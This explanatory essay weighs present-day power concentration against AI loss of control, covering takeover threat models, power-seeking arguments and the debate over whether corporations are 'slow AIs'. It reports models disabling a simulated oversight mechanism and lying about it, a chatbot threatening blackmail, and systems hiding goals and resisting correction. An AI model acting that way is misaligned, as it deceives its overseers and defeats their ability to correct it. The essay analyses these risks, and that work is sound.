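# Present-day power concentration and the argument that humans could lose control of AI

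## What "power concentration" and "loss of control" mean

Power concentration means that a small number of people or organisations hold a large and growing share of the ability to decide outcomes for others. It is an old subject in politics and economics, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. Loss of control, a concept from AI safety research, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In both cases most people can no longer change decisions that shape their lives, which is why writers often treat the two as one problem or as competing concerns.

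### Power, and who holds it now

Power here is the ability to decide outcomes for others. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to add that a powerful actor gets the outcomes it favours even when others resist. This condition distinguishes a landlord who owns every flat in town, and can set the rent whether tenants like it or not, from a popular baker whose customers are happy to pay the price of the bread.

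Google's position in search gives it platform power, the power a service has when others need it to reach their public. Google shows machine-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers opt out of these summaries without losing their search ranking (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). A publisher that depends on search traffic could not get these terms alone. In September the CMA (2026) updated further proposals to help people choose their search provider on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser.

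The supply of AI chips and computing capacity is an example of concentrated corporate power. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Anyone who wants to train a large model will probably have to deal with one of these four companies.

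State power is older and reaches further. *Extreme power concentration*, a research profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so they can't reliably vote out the people who govern them. It also reports that power is still widely spread, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

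Concentration is therefore a matter of degree. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a future in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Google's hold over publishers falls well short of that, because a regulator contested it.

### Control, and two ways to lose it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February, defines loss of control by two conditions: at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control", and getting control back is "extremely costly or impossible". Both conditions are hard to meet. The review mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. Alignment is how far a system pursues what the people it should serve want, and nobody wanted those threats, so the chatbot was misaligned. But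 its makers could still change it or switch it off, so they had not lost control of it in this sense.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes a wider definition of loss of control from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That definition covers the risks that arise when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

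Humans could lose control of AI in two ways. In active loss of control, AI systems work against the people trying to oversee them. The extreme form is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power from humans. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions because the systems are good at them, or because competitors are doing the same, until nobody can exercise real oversight, even though no system has rebelled. Across a whole society, this becomes gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both. People who agree that "loss of control" is likely may therefore expect quite different futures.

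The word "anyone" in the definition distinguishes loss of control from power concentration. If a dictator has an AI army that obeys every order, power is about as concentrated as it can be, but there is no loss of control because the dictator still controls the AI.

### The standard argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a well-known version of the usual argument for expecting an active loss of control. Its six premises can be condensed into four steps.

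1. Developers build highly capable AI systems that can make plans and carry them out on their own. They have strong incentives to do so, because such systems are worth a great deal to whoever has them.
2. Some of these systems have goals that their makers did not intend. Training can reward a stand-in for the real goal: in one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
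3. Power is useful for most goals, so these systems seek it. A system that wants almost anything will do better with more resources, and it will do worse if someone switches it off.
4. Correction fails. A system with unintended goals has a reason to hide them during testing and to resist changes afterwards, and if it is capable enough it succeeds. Humans end up permanently without power.

Critics have disputed every step. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes sceptics who hold that AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The most disputed step is the third, known as instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals come to use the same means.

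### Does useful mean sought?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use "power" in this step to mean the tendency of a goal-directed system to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with nearly any objective. They warn against reading it as political or economic power in the everyday sense, so it is not quite the power of Google or of a government.

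In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosophy paper from June, Thorstad (2026) argues that the step moves from a modest claim to a very strong one. The modest claim, which few people deny, is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. It does not follow that a wide range of agents will seek power, let alone that they will seek enough to permanently disempower humanity, which is what the argument requires. Thorstad compares power to money, which would serve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

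Defenders answer that step 2 fills this gap, since a misaligned system may not care about other people or the law. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. He adds that the known examples of badly misdirected goals often come from very simple systems, and that language models understand moral reasons well. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

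That last piece of evidence is weak, because a good answer to a hypothetical question shows what a model can say about right and wrong, but much less about what it will do halfway through a long task. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Those tests are not decisive either, because the instruction strongly encouraged the behaviour.

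There is also a mathematical case for the third step. Alexander Turner and colleagues published it in 2021, and Thorstad examines it at length. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. So a state has power if an agent in it is well placed to get whatever it might turn out to want.

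Turner and colleagues then prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down for good. Each room leads to further states, while shutdown leads nowhere. If shutdown carries the highest reward, the agent will shut itself down. But if the same rewards are shuffled among the states, the highest one will usually land in one of the rooms, and in that sense staying switched on is the better choice under "most" goals.

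Thorstad has three replies. First, an AI system can avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Second, the result is fragile. If the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour entering it. So either engineers have an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The third reply seems the strongest. Developers train an AI system, imperfectly, towards some goals and away from others, rather than choosing its rewards at random, so the number of bad goals it might have had is weak evidence of how likely it is to have one.

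This weakens the argument without refuting it. Thorstad claims only that the leading defences fail to establish the strong version of instrumental convergence, so training may still produce systems of the dangerous kind. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The third step is therefore more informative about the systems that the argument's defenders fear than about ordinary ones.

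Experiments have not settled whether humans could lose control of AI. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" based on them. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, and AI developers have since built much more capable ones.

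### Why "long-term" misleads

People often treat power concentration as the present problem and loss of control as the long-term one. The long-term label once fitted loss of control. Carlsmith's premises were about what would happen by 2070. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to automate all human tasks by 2047, and an even chance of automating all occupations only by 2116.

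Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But in November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports the lectures and his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would have as little success as one person trying to stop the US military.

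Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, which he hopes governments will prevent. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a forecast for the next year alone that was closer to 10% than to 1%.

These are one researcher's judgements, which he describes as rough. In February, the International AI Safety Report 2026 stated that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that experts disagreed about whether catastrophic outcomes were plausible at all. Christiano's alarm is based largely on what he saw in the three to six months before he spoke. He may be wrong about the date, but his warning is about the next three years, so anyone who dismisses it needs a reason other than the risk being far off.

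The label is also inaccurate for power concentration, because the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs define lies in the future too. People can observe some of both power concentration and loss of control now, but can only predict the rest.

### Five ways to relate them

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put misaligned AI and power concentration in different categories of risk, but add that the categories overlap and amplify each other. Some writers connect the two more closely, and others deny that connecting them is helpful. There are five main positions, and a person can hold more than one of them.

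1. The two are the same thing: corporations and states are already powerful, goal-driven systems that escape human control, so the feared machine exists.
2. Loss of control is a distraction: warnings about a future takeover draw attention away from the people and companies that hold power now, and so serve them.
3. Power concentration is evidence: the trouble people have in making companies and governments serve the public indicates how hard it will be to make advanced AI do so.
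4. Power concentration is a cause: when a few competing organisations decide how fast to build AI and how much oversight to accept, humanity is more likely to lose control of it later.
5. The two are separate risks: AI that obeys its owners perfectly could still leave a few people ruling everyone else, so solving one problem does not solve the other.

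## The view that corporations and states are already the feared machine

Science fiction writer Ted Chiang's December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News is the best-known statement of the view that the feared machine already exists. BuzzFeed News had asked a group of writers to consider the forces that shaped the year, and Chiang chose the technology industry's fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

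### Strawberry fields

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI given the job of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more, and eventually works out that it would pick the most if it destroyed civilisation and covered the Earth in strawberry fields. People die as a side effect, not because the AI is hostile to them.

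Chiang writes that most people find the strawberry picker scenario absurd. He suggests that some technologists take it seriously because they are used to organisations that behave the same way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which he says every tech start-up wishes it could do. His examples include Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

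Chiang next argues that corporations lack insight, by which he means the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that the AIs in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could, yet never considered whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't consider this either. The people in charge of a company are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and it pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. Outside control was missing too, since governments had left the internet almost entirely unregulated, much as nobody in the stories can reach the AI's off switch.

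Chiang concludes from this that the fear reflects the habits of the people who hold it. He says "superintelligence" is so vague that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems, but technologists imagine a ruthless monopolist. In his view, billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He considers whether their fear is a ploy and concludes that it is probably sincere.

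Chiang worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which is power concentration in the ordinary sense. These companies dominate their markets without raising prices for consumers, so they escape the traditional test for a monopoly, and it is almost impossible to run a business online without using Google. Publishers faced the problem he described in 2026, when they needed a British regulator to get better terms from Google.

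The comparison is older than his essay. Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* describes a different doomsday story, in which humans reward an AI by pressing a button whenever it gives a right answer. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have the button pressed at top speed. The post argues that corporations are already such a machine. In its account, the pursuit of profit long came close to improving people's lives, because companies made money by selling better products. But the two goals were never identical, and at some point companies became powerful enough to reshape the world to suit themselves.

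This version is more exact than Chiang's in one way, because it explains why the machine would look harmless at first. The blogger called it thrown together and attached "about a million caveats", mostly about how hard it is to say whether the pursuit of profit ever benefited people in general, given the history of racism and colonialism.

### Using the comparison to predict

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, uses the likeness to forecast what AI will do, whereas Chiang uses it to dismiss a future danger. Stross had been writing about the idea since 2010 and was halfway through writing a talk on it when he came across Chiang's essay. Stross (2017) gave the talk, *Dude, you broke the future!*, at a hackers' congress in Leipzig that December, and the text appeared in January 2018.

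Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He says they are artificial, have goals, and are persons in law, and that they replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. He also applies instrumental convergence to them. Whether a company exists to brew beer or sell life insurance, it needs revenue, or it goes bankrupt or a bigger company takes it over.

Because these slow AIs have existed for centuries, Stross looks at how past attempts to control them have gone. Some have worked. In his main example, cars, four-wheel brakes were optional in the 1930s and seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and regulators changed both. But control often fails, because industries capture their regulators or move faster than the law. The European Union required websites to warn people about tracking cookies only in 2011, though the warnings would have been useful in the mid-1990s.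 Europe's highest court did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until eight years after the company was founded, by which time it had put taxi companies out of business.

Stross therefore expects companies to use new kinds of AI for their own ends before regulators can catch up. He names four uses: propaganda aimed at individual voters, convincing fake video, apps that learn how to addict each user, and an app that directs mobs to their victims by location.

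He predicted that good tools for faking video would arrive in less than a decade, and they came sooner than that. But in the same talk he said he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, or that many people wanted it. Developers now compete to build AI systems that pursue long tasks on their own. The history of corporations is a decent guide to what owners will want from a technology, but it contains very little about what engineers will be able to build.

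Cory Doctorow, who reported on the talk in Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), grouped Stross with Chiang and himself, and took all three to believe that tech leaders project a fear of their own businesses onto computers. The talk partly supports this reading, since Stross calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", but Stross's forecasts don't depend on this claim about tech leaders.

### A longer history of artificial agents

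David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, also discussed the comparison in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (Runciman, 2017), a talk at a symposium for AI researchers. In his later book on the subject, *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023), he describes states and corporations, such as the United Kingdom and BP, as superhuman machines that people built for their own convenience. He writes that these machines have made people richer and longer lived, and have the power to kill them all.

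Runciman takes the idea from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an artificial man and compared it to a watch. For Runciman, the state isn't really a robot, since nobody can see or touch it, and it isn't quite an AI either. The historian George Dyson had read Hobbes's state as a kind of artificial brain, but Runciman points out that Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence and thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. The state can still act on a scale no person can match, and its design lets it keep acting even with a fool in charge. Runciman calls this an artificial agent.

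That seems a better description than "slow AI", because it doesn't require anyone to believe that a company or a government has a mind. It also helps Runciman explain why modern states and companies spread so fast, since people could copy the design from one place to another. Denmark and South Korea share the design but little else, and both are prosperous. Over the past two centuries, life expectancy more than doubled, and economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow quickly. Futurists call the moment when advancing machines transform human life "the Singularity". Runciman calls the rise of states and corporations the First Singularity, and AI may bring the second.

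None of this makes AI less dangerous in Runciman's account. He expects states and corporations, which built AI, to fight over who controls it, and he raises the worse possibility that they will cooperate with AI systems and leave people out. Until now states have always needed people as their parts, which gives those people some hold over them. That hold weakens if machines can do the work of soldiers and officials. This is close to gradual disempowerment, so Runciman takes a loss of control seriously on the basis of the same comparison that Chiang uses to dismiss it.

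### Machines without intentions

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi present the current scholarly form of the comparison in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that nobody can keep track of everything millions of people do, so large societies depend on institutions that summarise it. A price lets buyers and sellers trade without knowing how anyone made the product. A census puts people into categories so that officials can plan. Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining, which keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. In their account, a large language model is also a coarse-graining, because training compresses a vast amount of human writing into something people can use. Markets, bureaucracies and AI models are therefore all systems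 for processing social information.

Every summary leaves something out, and what it leaves out can make some people richer and others poorer. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators bought low-grade grain from farmers, mixed in just enough better grain, and sold the mixture at the higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that people will have the same trouble describing what AI is doing to them.

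Farrell and Shalizi disagree with Stross on a basic point. People have long talked about markets and bureaucracies as if they were intelligent agents, friendly or hostile, but Farrell and Shalizi say that neither these systems nor existing AI has anything one could reasonably call intentions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had already argued that people should not view large models primarily as intelligent agents. The 2026 paper calls it a "category error" to treat them as self-motivated agents in the making. If that is right, corporations are not already the feared machine, and AI is not becoming one.

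This approach works well on bureaucracy. Some enthusiasts expect AI to carry out a leader's orders exactly, with no officials in between to distort them. That would be a large step towards extreme concentration of power. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than pass on orders. America's War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much one was worth in terms of the other. They also doubt that AI would let leaders see clearly what happens below them. When China's central government judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials manipulated the figures. If it judged them by AI-written reports, they would have a strong reason to manipulate whatever the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy that uses language models will be harder to control than critics fear and enthusiasts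 hope.

The claim about a category error is less convincing. A language model may be a summary of human writing, but developers now connect such models to software that lets them run commands and work towards a goal for hours. Putting the model in the same category as a library or a market doesn't show how such a system will behave. "Summary of text" is also a poor description of the models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in the laboratory tests mentioned earlier. Farrell and Shalizi say that they are neither testing the opposing view nor predicting the future, and that they want researchers to study how existing AI and existing institutions affect each other. That is a good reason to do such studies, but it gives no particular reason to think that a takeover won't happen.

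### Stars and fusion plants

The best-known reply to Chiang is *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, which Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published on Slate Star Codex in early 2018. Alexander calls Chiang's comparison a good point and extends it. Evolution relentlessly favours whatever reproduces, capitalism favours whatever makes money, and politics favours whatever wins elections. All three are optimisation processes, which push towards one result and ignore most of what people care about, and a superintelligent AI might be another.

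He gives the example of Facebook. Its employees know that people enjoy having friends offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on it. This largely solves Chiang's puzzle about insight. Chiang thought it odd that a brilliant machine would never ask whether strawberry fields were a good idea, yet he also says that companies full of people who could ask this carry on regardless. An AI might likewise understand that humans would object, but have no reason to care.

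Alexander rejects the step from the likeness to the conclusion that the fear is absurd. He compares it to arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, so stars are the real fusion plants, and therefore nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Stars and fusion plants do produce energy by the same process, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the same way, the existence of companies that behave like a runaway AI doesn't make a runaway AI any less likely.

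Chiang writes that Silicon Valley has created "a devil in their own image", which suggests projection, or unconsciously attributing one's own traits to others, though he never uses the word. Alexander says that he is very reluctant to diagnose projection in a patient he doesn't know well. He describes a patient who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them.

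Anyone can also make this kind of charge against any belief, true or false, so it doesn't help show whether the belief is true. Alexander jokes that Einstein, a superstar who helped science departments suck up money from the humanities, naturally imagined black holes, stars that suck up everything around them, and that the physicists who set off the events that led to Hiroshima naturally believed in chain reactions. Black holes and chain reactions are real, whatever story someone invents about why physicists believed in them.

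Alexander's last objection is that Chiang has the history wrong. The theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Alexander compares focusing on the tycoons to noticing that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, pointing to sexual harassment in Hollywood, and concluding that the real problem isn't global warming.

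This objection is weaker than the one about fusion. Philosophers can invent an idea that then spreads among billionaires because it suits their worldview. Farrell and Shalizi trace the idea to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vernor Vinge's, and say that many of the people who built and funded today's AI believed in it. That may explain its popularity, but an idea from a novel can still be correct, so Alexander's main objection applies here too. The disagreement has continued. Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*, which Farrell and Shalizi cite as an example of the debate they want to leave behind. It is also one of the two papers that Farrell contrasts in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

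Some of Alexander's readers complained that he had given no reason to think superintelligent AI would be dangerous. He answered that he would reply to an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one. One reader thought Chiang had made one by saying that superintelligence might take almost any form. Another replied that if a billion forms are equally likely, anyone who thinks most of them are safe lacks imagination. Both readers counted possible minds as if developers picked one at random, which is the mistake Thorstad found in the mathematical case for power-seeking.

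Chiang later argued directly against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs design ever better versions of themselves. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he found the idea less plausible the more he examined its assumptions. In the interview with the journalist Ezra Klein (*Ted Chiang*, 2022), he predicted slow progress instead. He said software was then simpler than an amoeba and would have to match an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee before it got anywhere near humans. Progress has not followed that order. By 2023, as Runciman notes, OpenAI's GPT-4 was scoring in the top 10% on law school bar exams, though nobody had built a convincing artificial dog. Chiang could fairly say that passing an exam isn't the same as having a will of one's own, but the sequence he described is no longer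 much of a reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time.

### Was Chiang writing about AI at all?

A reader called komponisto made the best reply to Alexander, in the comments on the Slate Star Codex post. komponisto wrote that Chiang was really arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. On this reading, Alexander refuted a claim Chiang never made, because the argument could show AI to be safe only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believes it isn't.

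Much of the essay supports komponisto. Chiang complains that society "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics". He ends by asking companies to recognize the consequences of what they do, and to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. In the interview with Klein he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked Klein to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about new technology, because losing a job to it would no longer ruin them.

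Other sentences support Alexander. Chiang makes a plain statement about an AI laboratory: "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". He says that recent advances don't make him worry about a superintelligent AI "waking up", partly because robots were still far from being able to scramble eggs in someone's kitchen. The most important sentence is about the doomsayers' fears: "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Read strictly, this means only that a sincere fear proves nothing, and Alexander would agree. But Chiang immediately explains the threat away by adding that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue.

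The essay is mostly about capitalism, but it also dismisses the danger from AI. Alexander's reply defeats the dismissal. The fact that companies already behave like this doesn't show that no AI ever will, and neither does anything about Elon Musk's psychology. The Denmark example has the same gap. Some fears about AI are fears about capitalism, but the fear of losing control of AI isn't one of them. A generous welfare state would help someone who loses a job to a machine, but it wouldn't help anyone regain control of AI systems that had escaped.

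The criticism of corporations still stands, and Alexander hardly disputes it. Whether Uber's loans were predatory and whether Google has too much power over other businesses do not depend on what any future AI will do. Chiang's wish to worry about Google and not about DeepMind is now harder to defend, because the British case over search summaries concerned both Google's AI and its market power.

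This criticism has also drawn objections, though from economics and politics. Some of Alexander's readers thought singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning, since every economic system gives people bad incentives, and those that rely more on state force may well be worse. That is a fair point against Chiang, who says little about governments except that they regulate too little. It is weaker against Runciman, who counts states among the machines and blames them for global wars and colonial exploitation.

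## The view that takeover warnings serve those who hold power now

Chiang thought the tycoons who say they fear AI are probably sincere. A more suspicious view is that AI companies benefit when the public worries about a machine takeover.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the general case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, arguing that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It says companies use grand stories about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, to make one future look inevitable and to quell criticism. The institute wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful.

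O'Sullivan argues the point at greater length in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. While people debate whether a future AI might wipe out humanity, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device plans each route, monitors bathroom breaks and fires anyone who falls behind. The executives who warn of catastrophe, meanwhile, pose as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that O'Sullivan notes conveniently requires huge investment, minimal regulation and very few people making the decisions.

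Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. The article appeared in the newsletter of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953 tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have found a new method, talking about enormous harms that haven't happened yet. *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (Common Dreams, 2026), an opinion piece from September, is less dismissive of safety work. It calls for stronger safeguards, independent oversight of AI and confronting corporate power.

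This view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, that takeover warnings draw attention away from present harms, depends on what the public and legislatures attend to. The second, that the warnings produce rules favouring the companies that are already dominant, depends on what the rules say. The third, that companies issue the warnings for that purpose, depends on what their leaders intend. A warning's sincerity does not determine whether it distracts people.

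### What warnings do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

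Participants then rated various outcomes. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings. The p-values give the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they were testing dozens of hypotheses.

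| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

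Only one of these results suggests that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. That result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the third and largest study. The clearest result came from the first study, where existential headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

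*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing the same message for three years. They could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited hearings, staff and days in session, and a bill that takes up a committee's spring may push another into the next year. The results also provide no evidence about worry over the power of AI companies, which is what AI Now most wants people to notice. The immediate harms that concerned participants most were things like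 bias, misinformation and job losses.

Still, the experiments count against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening stories about the future crowd out ordinary people's concern about the present. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Kayser-Bril guesses that politicians and journalists found the end of civilisation easier to relate to than statistical bias. If so, they differ from the public, and the distraction claim has to be about them.

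### What warnings do to legislatures

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles and interviews so that they could check each step. In their version it has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves; it lets AI companies frame public discussion around the future; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
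2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment soared. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy discussions by playing down risks, so executives can evidently influence policy without warning of catastrophe. This only partly answers the argument, because a company that would have had influence anyway may still gain more by being the only one that seems to understand the danger.

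They have a better case on legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, which Google, OpenAI and Meta had opposed.

Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence. The order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as with the most powerful models, which Swoboda and colleagues take to show that present harms stayed on the policy agenda. O'Sullivan replies that the order mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest obligations on large models and future systems. Both descriptions are fair. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what the order would have contained if nobody had warned about extinction, and there might have been no order at all. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025,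 including both the protections against present harms and the rules for future systems.

Kayser-Bril gives a European example. Commission documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This is good evidence that the executives' warning reached the Commission's president, but weaker evidence that it caused her push for lighter rules, since a politician who worries about European companies falling behind already has reason to want them.

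Swoboda and colleagues also cite data showing that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew after talk of extinction spread in 2023, and that organisations working on current harms kept their funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. These data rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but talk of extinction could still have drawn some attention away from them. ChatGPT had just made almost every AI topic more popular, and interest in bias might have grown faster if extinction hadn't been in the news.

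In early 2025 they could reply that there was little evidence of companies consistently framing the discussion around future risks, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were doing so every few weeks. Regulation of present harms continued that year, which suggests that talk of future risks did not crowd it out. Britain's order on Google's search summaries came in June, and strict European liability rules, which make companies pay for damage from defective products, start to apply on 9 December. Experts also still worry about power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* asked 272 of them to pick, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most over five years. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

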